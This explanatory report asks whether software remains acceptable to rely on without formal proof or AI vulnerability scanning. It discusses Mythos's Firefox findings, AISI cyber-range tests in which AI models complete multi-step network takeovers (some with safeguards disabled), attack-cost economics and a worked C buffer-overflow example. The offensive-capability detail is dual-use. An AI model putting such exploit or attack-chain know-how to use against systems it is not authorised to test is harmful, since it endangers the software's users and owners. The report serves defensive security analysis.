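# Is software still acceptable to rely on if it has been neither formally verified nor checked by AI?

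## The claim, and how software came to be trusted before AI

Software security aims to stop attackers from making a program do things its owner did not allow. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do this, and an exploit is a working method or program that uses the flaw. Software makers have long searched for vulnerabilities with human code review, testing, scanners that apply fixed rules, and fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see if any make it fail. This report calls these methods conventional review. A much smaller group of engineers uses formal verification, which means proving mathematically, with a machine checking the proof, that a program meets a written specification of what it must or must not do. A newer kind of check, which appeared in the past few years, uses a large language model to read the source code and search it for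 vulnerabilities.

That kind of check became famous in the spring of 2026. On 7 April, according to profserious's *The 'Mythos Moment'*, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. Later that month, Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had found, according to *Firefox*, a notice on the Linux developer news site LWN. Some commentators soon concluded that, before long, nobody should count software as secure unless an AI has written it or searched it for vulnerabilities, or a proof covers it.

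### Four claims in one

That conclusion runs together four claims, and a person can accept one of them while rejecting the rest.

The mildest version of the claim is that software with only conventional review behind it is riskier to run than it was a few years ago, even if its code hasn't changed. Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), holds a similar view and in May 2026 urged organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as large numbers of hidden flaws come to light in quick succession, The Record reported. Whether the claim is true depends on what attackers can now do and how fast defenders respond. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that AI that finds flaws favours defenders, provided they can fix the flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. Davis (2026), in *CHERI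 memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD*, doubts that anyone can yet tell whether such AI is a radical shift or one more useful search technique.

A stronger claim is that a careful maker now owes its users an AI check, meaning an AI search whose findings people have sorted and acted on. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, argues in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that projects which skip AI analysers leave attackers "time and opportunity to find and exploit the flaws you don't find". The technology writer Nate B. Jones went further in *271 bugs found in Firefox, zero written by a human attacker* (May 2026), writing that hand-written code without adversarial machine review "starts to look incomplete". Lawyers have begun to ask whether the legal standard of care is moving the same way, as Skadden's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery*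 (2026) discusses. The NCSC is more cautious. It advises organisations to ask first what they want to achieve and whether AI is the best way to achieve it, according to Digital Watch's summary, *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*.

Jones also claims that people may come to trust AI-generated code more than human-written code. This needs different evidence. People wrote nearly all of Firefox, so the 271 fixes show that an AI can find mistakes in human code, but not that it would have made fewer. MindStudio's *Human-Written Code vs AI-Reviewed Code*, a vendor's article that spread Jones's argument, treats review and authorship differently. It recommends AI review but concedes that AI-generated code has a "well-documented trust problem" of its own.

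A more careful version of the authorship claim relies on proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would take AI-generated code over handcrafted code if the AI can also prove the code correct, and expects such proofs to become common. The computer scientist Adam Chlipala, in *Rewrite All the Code, All the Time*, expects code to become a throw-away product that tools regenerate from formal specifications whenever requirements change. In both cases, the reason to trust the code is the proof. A proof of the same property for a hand-written program would be worth just as much to the person running it, so the AI's advantage is that it could write code and proof together cheaply.

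The remaining claim is that only formally verified code is good enough. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by Galois, a company that works in formal verification, comes close to it. The article argues that the answer is to prove software correct, and that defenders will lose a race to find bugs faster. But it is about critical software, such as the parts that isolate memory or control access. Galois' companion article, *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, grants that verified systems are "still rare, expensive, and mostly isolated from one another". Applying the claim to all software would mean giving up almost every program now in use.

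### One flaw, and several ways to look for it

A small example is the easiest way to see what each kind of check can achieve. The function below, in the programming language C, stores a name received over a network. The variable `len` holds the name's length in bytes.

```c
void store_name(const char *input, size_t len) {
    char name[64];              /* room for 64 bytes */
    uint16_t n = len;
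    if (n <= 64)                /* refuse names that do not fit */
        memcpy(name, input, len);
    /* ... use the name ... */
}
```

The program sets aside 64 bytes, puts the name's length, `len`, into a second variable `n`, and copies the name only if `n` is at most 64. But `n` has only 16 bits, so it can hold numbers from 0 to 65,535 and then starts again from zero. If an attacker sends a name of 65,536 bytes, `n` is 0, the test passes, and the program copies all 65,536 bytes into a space meant for 64. In general, `n` is the remainder when `len` is divided by 65,536, and the copy overflows the space whenever `len` is more than 64 but that remainder is 64 or less.

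The surplus bytes overwrite whatever lies next in memory. This often includes the address where the program will continue when the function ends, so on a system without further defences, an attacker who chooses those bytes can choose what the program does next. This is a buffer overflow, one kind of memory-safety flaw (a flaw that lets a program read or write memory it should not). *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities to memory-safety flaws, though that figure probably fits large programs in C and C++ better than software in general. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a similar flaw that fuzzers had missed for years, in which adding more than 65,535 rows to a table on a web page overflowed a 16-bit field.

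A human reviewer reading `store_name` sees a length check with a reassuring comment beside it. A good reviewer may notice that the check tests `n` while the copy uses `len`, but a tired one may miss it. A rule-based scanner, or a compiler with its strictest warnings on, will probably flag the third line, because putting a large number into a small variable is a known pattern. Such tools find only the patterns that somebody has written a rule for. In *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), Stenberg writes that curl's developers fix every warning from six of these tools, yet an AI tool still produced over two hundred new potential problems.

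A fuzzer runs the function repeatedly on generated names and watches for a crash, which requires no understanding of the code. If all its names are shorter than 65,536 bytes, it will never find this flaw. Among longer names, 65 lengths in every 65,536 trigger the overflow, about one in a thousand, so a fuzzer that tried long names at random would probably find it soon. But Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who moved from formal verification to fuzzing, notes that a fuzzer's success depends largely on how many inputs it tries, which is a reason to keep them short. Donaldson likes fuzzing because it works on very large programs and finds bugs that developers care about. It gives no guarantee, though, and Donaldson quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

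An AI check is closer to what an expert attacker does. The model reads the code, guesses at a possible attack, builds an input to try it, runs the test, and reports the result. Mozilla's engineers, quoted by LWN, say that elite researchers rely largely on reasoning through source code to find bugs that fuzzers can't, and that models now excel at this too. Here the model might notice that the comment says the code refuses names that do not fit, but that the code can accept one. Stenberg lists spotting such mismatches between comments and code among the strengths of AI analysers. The model could then send a 65,536-byte name to confirm its guess.

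People still have to sort the results. Curl's security team cut the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in a Mythos report to one. A clean report also doesn't guarantee that the code has no vulnerabilities. Fort, whose company AISLE sells a competing tool, says that AISLE found six more vulnerabilities in curl after Mythos had checked the code, each of which received a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Fort has an interest in saying so, but the general point doesn't depend on this example. After a review, a fuzzing campaign or an AI check, a maker can honestly claim only that it searched in particular ways, with a particular amount of effort, and fixed what it found.

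Formal verification starts from a different place, with the specification. For this function it might be: for every input and every length, `store_name` writes nothing outside the 64 bytes of `name`. An attempt to prove this of the code above gets stuck. The proof would need the fact that whenever the remainder of `len` is at most 64, `len` itself is at most 64, and 65,536 is a counterexample. So the failed proof exposes the flaw. Suppose the programmer repairs it by testing `len` directly:

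- If `len` is more than 64, the function copies nothing, so it writes nothing outside `name`.
- If `len` is at most 64, the copy fills positions 0 to `len` − 1. The last of these is at most 63, and `name` has positions 0 to 63, so every write lands inside.

Those two cases cover every possible length, including lengths that nobody would think to test. For a real program, the argument can run to many thousands of lines, and a small program called a proof checker checks each step. The maker can then make the much stronger claim that, given these assumptions, no input can make this function write outside `name`.

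However, the proof assumes that the compiler translates the C code faithfully, that `memcpy` behaves as documented, and that the hardware and the proof checker work. Together, such assumptions make up the trusted base. The specification also guarantees less than it seems to. If a sender supplies 5 bytes and the surrounding program reports a length of 64, the repaired function copies those 5 bytes and then the next 59 in memory, which might include part of a password. Every write is still inside `name`, so the theorem is true, but the program may leak secrets. As Donaldson points out, a proof checker cannot catch this kind of mistake in the specification. Heiser (2026) adds a similar caveat about seL4, the first operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code is correct, calling it bug-free "in a strong sense (subject to assumptions)".

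### What people accepted before

People relied on software even though very little of it was ever formally verified. *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*, by the security firm zkSecurity, describes what a typical project did before AI: tests and fuzzing, an outside audit or two before a major release, perhaps a reward for outsiders who reported flaws, and some monitoring. When a flaw was found anyway, the developer published a fix and users installed it.

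People who understood this arrangement didn't think the software was flawless. Curl has 188 CVEs and more than twenty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Few users saw the CVEs as a reason to stop using it. If anything, a long list of published and repaired flaws is a mildly good sign, because it means somebody is looking for them. A program with no CVEs may be excellent, or nobody may have examined it.

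The arrangement rested on two conditions that rarely needed stating. Flaws had to come to light slowly enough for makers to fix them, and users needed some time to install each fix before attackers exploited the flaw. Schneier (2026) wrote in September that the time to install a fix has shrunk to "immediately", partly because AI can work backwards from a fix to an exploit. Audits are also affected, because an audit that found nothing is less reassuring once other people can search much harder for flaws. zkSecurity goes as far as calling a three-year-old audit "almost worthless" in most cases, even for code that has hardly changed. That is probably too strong, since the flaws that the audit found and the maker repaired are still gone. A proof does not lose value as people get better at finding flaws, as long as the code and the assumptions stay the same.

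### What "acceptable to rely on" means

The standard has roughly been that software, even with flaws, is acceptable to rely on when the remaining risk is tolerable given the harm a failure would do, the alternatives people actually have, and the cost of making the software safer. Kleppmann states the core economic point, which is that for most systems, bugs have had a lower expected cost than the proofs that would remove them.

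Whether an AI check is worth buying depends on its price and on how much damage a break-in would do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a check costs $20,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious break-in from 2% to 1%. For a small single-player game, where a break-in might do $100,000 of damage, the check saves an average of $1,000 a year, so it isn't worth buying. For a hospital network, where a break-in might do $50 million of damage, it saves an average of $500,000 a year, not counting the harm to patients whose treatment is delayed. If the check cost $500 a year, it would be worth buying for the game too.

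The available alternatives can matter as much as price. A hospital may depend on an old scanner whose software the manufacturer will never update and whose source code nobody outside the company can see. Refusing to rely on that software may mean having no scanner. It is probably better to disconnect the scanner from the internet and monitor the network around it. New Zealand's NCSC (2026), advising on vulnerabilities that AI discovers, still calls effective security controls the best line of defence. Hardware can also protect a flawed program. CHERI, the hardware design that Davis discusses, makes the processor check memory accesses against set bounds, so the faulty `store_name` would stop when it tried to write outside `name` instead of letting an attacker take control. The flaw would remain, and an attacker could still crash the program, which is a nuisance in a game but could be dangerous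 in a hospital.

The comparison also depends on whose losses it counts. Kleppmann observes that users, not developers, bear much of the loss from bugs. A maker who counts only its own losses will stop checking too early, so a program can be acceptable to the company that sells it but not worth the risk for the hospital that runs it.

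## The argument from cheaper bug-finding

An AI check becomes more valuable as it gets easier for attackers to find flaws the maker missed. Finding a serious vulnerability used to take a skilled person days or weeks. Few people had the skill, so attackers and honest researchers alike concentrated on the software that paid best, and most other programs were partly protected because nobody skilled was examining them. AI models now do much of this work for the price of some computing time, which attackers can buy as easily as makers can. Flaws that once went unnoticed in those programs will therefore be found, and if the maker doesn't look for them, somebody else will find them.

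There is good evidence that the expertise is no longer scarce. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models on hacking puzzles, which it grades by how much experience a person would need to solve them. Expert puzzles, the hardest level, require ten years or more. No AI model could complete one before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* supports the same conclusion. It also describes an AI model that saved time and money by continuing an attack from where a different model had stopped.

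The evidence on obscurity is thinner. zkSecurity writes that advanced cryptographic code used to have an "accidental shelter", because few attackers understood it and simpler targets often held more money. The first two known exploits against live zero-knowledge circuits came in 2026. These circuits are programs that prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Neither exploit needed new cryptography. Both systems had made a mistake in a set-up step that auditors usually leave out, and zkSecurity says a very simple AI prompt detects it at once. The firm also cites a count of cryptocurrency hacks that rose from 16 in January 2026 to 50 in August, while August's losses were about half of July's. This fits with attackers moving on to smaller targets, but the count can't show that AI is the reason. zkSecurity also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells audits.

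It is less clear that AI helps both sides equally. Makers do benefit from it. In a two-week trial, AISI staff used several AI models to check a test copy of their own research platform, and found and fixed several configuration mistakes. But David Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Makers have one advantage in timing. The strongest AI models are closed, meaning that users reach them only through the developer, who can refuse or monitor hacking requests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best downloadable models match closed ones from four to seven months earlier. A maker with access to the closed models therefore has roughly that long before anyone can run something similar without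 safeguards.

### Breunig's version: outspend the attacker

In April 2026, the technology writer Drew Breunig argued in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that a system is secure only if its defenders spend more tokens on finding exploits than attackers will. A token is a chunk of text about the size of a short word, and AI companies charge by the token. "You don't get points for being clever," Breunig writes. "You win by paying more." The title refers to proof of work, the scheme in which cryptocurrency computers race to solve puzzles by brute force and the side with more computing power usually wins. Breunig expects development and review to be followed by a third phase of programming, called hardening, in which AI agents hunt for exploits until the budget runs out.

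The rule is based on an AISI test called The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each AI model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Breunig put the cost at $12,500 an attempt and stressed that none of the models showed diminishing returns, since they were still making progress when the tokens ran out.

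This is weaker support than it looks. AISI had planted a route through the network and given the AI models access to it, so the test measured skill at stringing weaknesses together more than skill at finding unknown flaws in well-reviewed code. Nobody defended the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

Spending more on tokens also brings diminishing returns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. In its example, an AI model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. On the same pattern, reaching 55% would take 1.25 billion. The cost of each success falls at first as the budget grows, then rises because long runs use more tokens on attempts that have already gone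 wrong.

Breunig's price, which works out at $125 per million tokens, also seems far too high. AISI later put the cost of a full 100-million-token run at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, or 85 cents per million. The same run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro, though these models got only part of the way through the attack on average. Mythos may have cost more per token than Opus, but most of the gap probably comes from how providers charge. An AI model re-reads the same text many times in a long run, and providers usually charge much less for text it has already read. Cheaper searches strengthen the general argument because more people can afford attacks, but they make it less plausible that only rich defenders can keep up.

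### What newer AI models can do

AI models improved quickly in AISI's later tests. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. By the summer, AISI's chart showed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completing the whole attack, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Each run was still limited to 100 million tokens, so the improvement came from the models, not bigger budgets. A large budget is still necessary, though. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, and that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do.

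AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 runs, at a median cost of $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

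AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other limits: no security team was watching, the network was smaller than most companies' networks, and a set-up mistake gave the AI models more initial access than AISI intended. But AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". The range did show that an AI model can find a way in that nobody had planted, which The Last Ones could not.

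### A worked example

An example with invented numbers helps show what repeated searching achieves. Suppose a program has 40 flaws, and each AI scan of its code has a 0.3 chance of finding any given flaw, whoever runs the scan. Suppose too that the scans are independent and that the maker fixes every flaw it finds.

If the maker has never scanned the software, an attacker who scans it once will find 12 of the 40 flaws on average. The probability of finding none is 0.7⁴⁰, or about one in 1.6 million.

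Now suppose that the maker scans ten times first. Each flaw survives with probability 0.7¹⁰, about 0.028, so about 1.1 of the 40 remain. For the attacker's scan to find a particular flaw, the flaw must have survived and the scan must hit it, which has probability 0.028 × 0.3, or about 0.0085. The chance that the attacker finds at least one flaw is then

1 − (1 − 0.0085)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.29.

Ten more scans by the maker would cut this to about 1%. A maker who scans is therefore far better off than one who doesn't, as we would expect from the argument. But Breunig's rule doesn't quite hold even here. A maker who scans ten times has outspent a one-scan attacker ten to one, and still has a 29% chance of losing. If the attacker also scans ten times, the chance rises to 67%.

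Some real flaws are harder to find than others. If the software also has five hard flaws, each of which a scan finds with probability only 0.01, ten scans by the maker will remove nearly all the easy flaws but leave, on average, about 4.5 of the five hard ones.

| Maker's scans | Easy flaws left | Hard flaws left | Chance that 1 attacker scan finds a flaw | Chance that 100 attacker scans find a flaw |
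|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 5 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 32% | over 99% |
| 20 | 0.03 | 4.1 | 5% | 97% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 1.8 | 2% | 73% |

The hard flaws barely matter against an attacker who tries once, raising the chance after ten scans only from 29% to 32%, but they matter a great deal against a patient attacker. A hundred attackers who each scan once are together as likely to find a flaw as one attacker who scans a hundred times, so the last column applies to a popular program even if no single attacker is patient.

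Breunig adds that the market value of an exploit determines how much a defender has to spend. Market value is probably a better guide than attackers' actual spending. Suppose each scan costs $100, ignoring the work of sorting and fixing what it finds. After the maker's first 20 scans, an attacker would spend about $2,000 on scans for each success. That would deter an attack on a small game but not on a browser. To raise the attacker's cost to $1 million, the maker needs about 620 scans, or $62,000. The maker's bill rises linearly while the attacker's rises exponentially, because each of the maker's scans removes the same fraction of whatever is left. This is good for defenders, but it depends on enough scans eventually finding everything.

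### When a search may stop

The programmer antirez rejects that assumption and argues that proof of work is the wrong comparison. Enough computing is guaranteed to solve a cryptocurrency puzzle, but repeated runs of an AI model on the same code eventually stop finding anything new. After that, the limit is the model's intelligence. The example antirez gives is a flaw in the networking code of the OpenBSD operating system. Triggering it requires the combination of a missing check, an integer overflow and a branch of the code that should never run under those conditions. In antirez's tests, weak models sometimes reported the first two because they resemble familiar mistakes, but failed to identify why the combination is dangerous.

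In the worked example, this would mean that a given AI model has zero chance of finding a hard flaw, instead of 0.01. The maker could scan a thousand times with that model and all five hard flaws would remain. If next year's model finds each with probability 0.3, the first attacker to use it has an 83% chance of finding at least one in a single scan. But if the maker gets the new model first and scans ten times, that chance falls to 4%. So antirez concludes that better models, and faster access to them, will matter more than computing power.

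Recent test results support antirez's argument. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones but never solved Zero Energy, though AISI says it might have done so with more tokens or different prompts. The security firm Irregular also tested the models on real software. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol had not identified, some in widely used programs. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs also cost much less than GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same price per token.

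When scans stop finding flaws, a maker therefore can't conclude that none are left. Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, recalls the security researcher Halvar Flake comparing the search for bugs to fishing in a murky lake. If nothing is biting, the lake may be empty, or the fisher may need a different pole or a net. In the worked example, after 20 scans, the next scan finds nothing new 95% of the time, yet about four flaws remain.

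Ecologists estimate fish populations by catching some fish, marking and releasing them, and checking how many of the next catch have marks. Applied to the original program, this method underestimates the number of flaws. Two scans would find about 12 flaws each, with 3.6 in common, which gives an estimate of 12 × 12 ÷ 3.6, or 40, but the program has 45. The estimate is low because it leaves out almost all the flaws that this kind of scan can't catch.

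Earlier experience with fuzzing also showed that using different tools finds more bugs than rerunning the same one. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* describes how someone would bring in a new five-line fuzzer and find many good bugs that the existing fuzzers had missed. It argues that twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more bugs than one fuzzer running for a year. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* examines flaws that remained after years of automated fuzzing. By analogy, a software maker with money for twenty scans should probably divide them among several AI models rather than run one model twenty times.

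Whether the flaws in a large program ever run out is disputed. *Escaping Cantor's Find-Fix Cycle* (Momot, 2025) cites an analysis by Jonathan Spring which holds that "there will always be more vulnerabilities in a given piece of software". Even if that is true, searching can still be worthwhile, since a maker gains a lot by leaving only flaws that cost more to find than they are worth to an attacker. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, describes the realistic goal as code without easily findable vulnerabilities.

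So a maker may reasonably stop when the next scan costs more than it is likely to save. With $100 scans, the first scan in the worked example costs about $8 for each flaw found, and the twenty-first about $2,000. A real maker doesn't know these figures in advance and has to guess them from how quickly the number of new findings is falling. The maker should still scan again when the code changes or a clearly stronger AI model comes out, preferably before attackers have the same model.

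### Shared fixes, long chains and late updates

Defenders have an advantage that Breunig's rule leaves out. A maker who finds and fixes a flaw protects everyone who installs the fix from any attacker who would have exploited that flaw. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) concludes that shared open-source components become more valuable, because the tokens spent on securing them benefit all their users. Attackers can spread their costs too, as Schneier points out, since one discovery may work against thousands of targets. But different attackers can still find the same flaw separately, while the maker has to fix it only once.

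Attackers also tend to need several flaws in a row. Taking over a computer through a web page, for example, may need one flaw to run code inside the browser, a second to get out of the browser's protected area and a third to control the operating system. If each of those three parts resembles the program in the table after ten scans, and the attacker scans each part once, the chance of finding a flaw in all three is 0.32³, or about 3%. This helps a defender who has scanned, but it does little for one who hasn't, because the attacker is then almost certain to find a flaw in each part. The protection also weakens if the attacker has a newer AI model that finds the hard flaws as readily as the easy ones. The chance at each part then rises to 85%, and the chance of getting through all three to 62%.

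Some links in an attack chain aren't software flaws. Martin reported that over the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly through basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Scanning the source code would not have removed those passwords.

The worked example also assumed that fixing a flaw removes it. For a user who hasn't installed the fix, the program is still in the top row of the table, and attackers can use the published fix to find the flaw. Schneier notes that a lot of older software, particularly in connected devices, has no security team to update it and sometimes can't be updated at all. Scanning that software won't make it safe, though its owner may still learn what to disconnect.

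Attacks so far suggest that these ordinary weaknesses matter more than undiscovered flaws. Software makers issued fixes at record rates over the summer, but by September officials had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise to come, because vulnerabilities "tolerated for far too long" could now be found and exploited at scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. But *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that none of the weaknesses exploited in those attacks were new. An attacker who finds a new flaw may use it quietly, so the record is surely incomplete. Still, it shows AI speeding up attacks on flaws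 that defenders already knew about, and it doesn't yet show large numbers of new ones.

### Which of the four claims this supports

The argument is good support for the mildest claim, that software with only conventional review is riskier than it was a few years ago. An unchanged program has the same flaws as before, but more people now have the means to find them. The increase in risk depends on where the program started. A program whose developers have already removed most of the easy flaws, as curl's have, starts further down the table than one that nobody has examined.

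How strongly this argument supports the claim that a careful maker owes its users an AI check depends on the program and its maker. The first few scans are such good value that a maker whose program is worth attacking, and who can get fixes to users, would need a good reason to skip them. The case is weaker for a small program that no attacker would gain much from, or for a maker with nobody to sort the results.

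The argument makes proofs more attractive, since a proof stays valid as long as its assumptions hold, while a stronger AI model can make an old scan out of date. It doesn't show that only formally verified code is good enough, because a program with a few flaws left can cost more to attack than an attacker would gain. It also doesn't support trusting AI-generated code over human-written code, because the same calculation applies whoever wrote the flaws.

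## What AI scans have found in software already in use

The invented program in the last section had 45 flaws, but nobody knows how many a real program has. The evidence therefore consists of what people and AI models have found so far: the public catalogue of CVEs, accounts from a few software makers, and the results of large scanning campaigns.

### The rise in published CVEs

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs published in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, stood at 97,664 the next morning, more than double the 48,150 for all of 2025. At mid-year, the security association FIRST was still forecasting about 66,000 for 2026, according to Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026).

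Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to a news report on figures from Google's threat researchers (Greig, 2026). The tracking website Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 in the first eight months. If Zero Day Clock counts in the same way as CVE.ICU, the catalogue grew by about 16,000 a month from September to mid-November.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searching drives most of the increase. This is his expert judgement rather than a measurement, since CVE entries need not record how a flaw was found. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 CVEs by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. So if Bressers is right, most of the growth comes from many other people and companies using AI tools.

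Microsoft's monthly security releases also grew abruptly, from 169 CVEs in April and 118 in May to 571 in June and 622 in July, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026). July's release set a record (Hendrix and Faler, *Bugmageddon?*, 2026). These totals need care, though, because only 208 of June's 571 were direct Microsoft CVEs.

The number of CVEs can rise without software getting worse. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) lists other reasons for the growth: the organisations that issue CVEs have been clearing backlogs, more projects publish advisories through GitHub, and many open-source projects are getting sustained attention for the first time. Epoch AI (2026) points out that the Linux kernel's developers gained the right to issue their own CVEs in February 2024 and then assigned them to thousands of fixes they had copied into older versions. This raised the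 count without making the kernel less secure.

An experiment at Arizona State University shows how much the number of flaws found can depend on how the search is done. Yan Shoshitaishvili and a team of undergraduates used older GPT models to search the Linux kernel and found about 300 flaws. Mythos had reportedly found 479. The team attributed the difference to the way Mythos's searches were organised, set up something similar for three GPT models, and found about 600. After they also trained the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities, the total reached about 1,000. By the end, the team was finding flaws faster than it could write them up.

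The CVE total is therefore good evidence that software in use before 2026 contained many flaws that conventional review had missed, but it is poor evidence of how many remain or how dangerous the flaws are. Trend Micro found that the share of CVEs rated critical has roughly halved as the total has grown, which suggests that much of the growth is in less serious flaws.

### Firefox

Firefox is a harder test than most software, because Mozilla and outside researchers had been fuzzing and auditing it for years. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers tried Claude Opus 4.6 on it in early 2026. They first asked the model to rediscover old Firefox CVEs, and it found a high percentage of them. But some of those flaws might have been described in its training data, so the researchers moved on to the current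 version, where any flaw it found would be new.

The model found its first flaw after twenty minutes. It was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. An attacker who can fill that memory may be able to influence what the program does. By the time the researchers had checked and submitted this report, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed Firefox. Over two weeks it scanned nearly 6,000 files, and the team sent Mozilla 112 reports. These contained 22 vulnerabilities, including 14 of high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities Mozilla fixed in Firefox in all of 2025.

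Mozilla's engineers then built their own search system, at first with Opus 4.6 and later with Mythos. In 2025 they had typically fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month. In April 2026 they fixed 423, which Mozilla breaks down as follows:

| How the bug came to light | Bugs fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in the same system | about 37 |
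| Mozilla's fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mozilla's AI searches found about nine times as many bugs that month as its other in-house methods. The comparison somewhat favors AI, because the fuzzers had been running for years and had already found the bugs they find easily, while Mythos was new to the code. But it's the right comparison for deciding whether another year of fuzzing would have been enough. One of the bugs was 15 years old and another was 20.

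Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. The security notice for Firefox 150 contained just over 40 CVEs because Mozilla groups bugs that it finds itself, and a single CVE in that release covered 154 of them. Before Mozilla published this account, SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) inferred that many of the 271 were probably minor, based on the number of CVEs in the notice and the three credited to Claude.

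A high rating means that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw, even if no one has shown how to attack Firefox with it. Mozilla bases the rating on the symptoms, typically a memory error, and assumes that a determined attacker could exploit the flaw. An attacker usually needs more than one such flaw, because they also have to escape the browser's protected area, called the sandbox. Some of the published bugs allow that escape, but they are useful only to an attacker who has already taken control inside the sandbox.

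Researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by altering prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Instead of fixing each case separately, Mozilla had made those templates unchangeable by default in the privileged part of the browser. Its logs show that the AI models tried this route many times and failed. A software maker can therefore prevent a whole type of attack through design, without an AI check or a proof.

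### Glasswing: from candidate to patch

Mythos reached Mozilla and other makers through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software before attackers have similar AI models. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Outsiders can't check most of that total. They can learn more from the company's dashboard for open-source software, where Anthropic (2026) publishes how many findings have reached each stage. These were the figures on 2 November:

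| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but they have reviewed only a sixth of the 37,966. Anthropic gives priority to those that look most severe, so the rest may well be weaker, and the same rate can't be assumed for them.

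Bugs counted as "confirmed" also include those that somebody had already reported, and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the affected code. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

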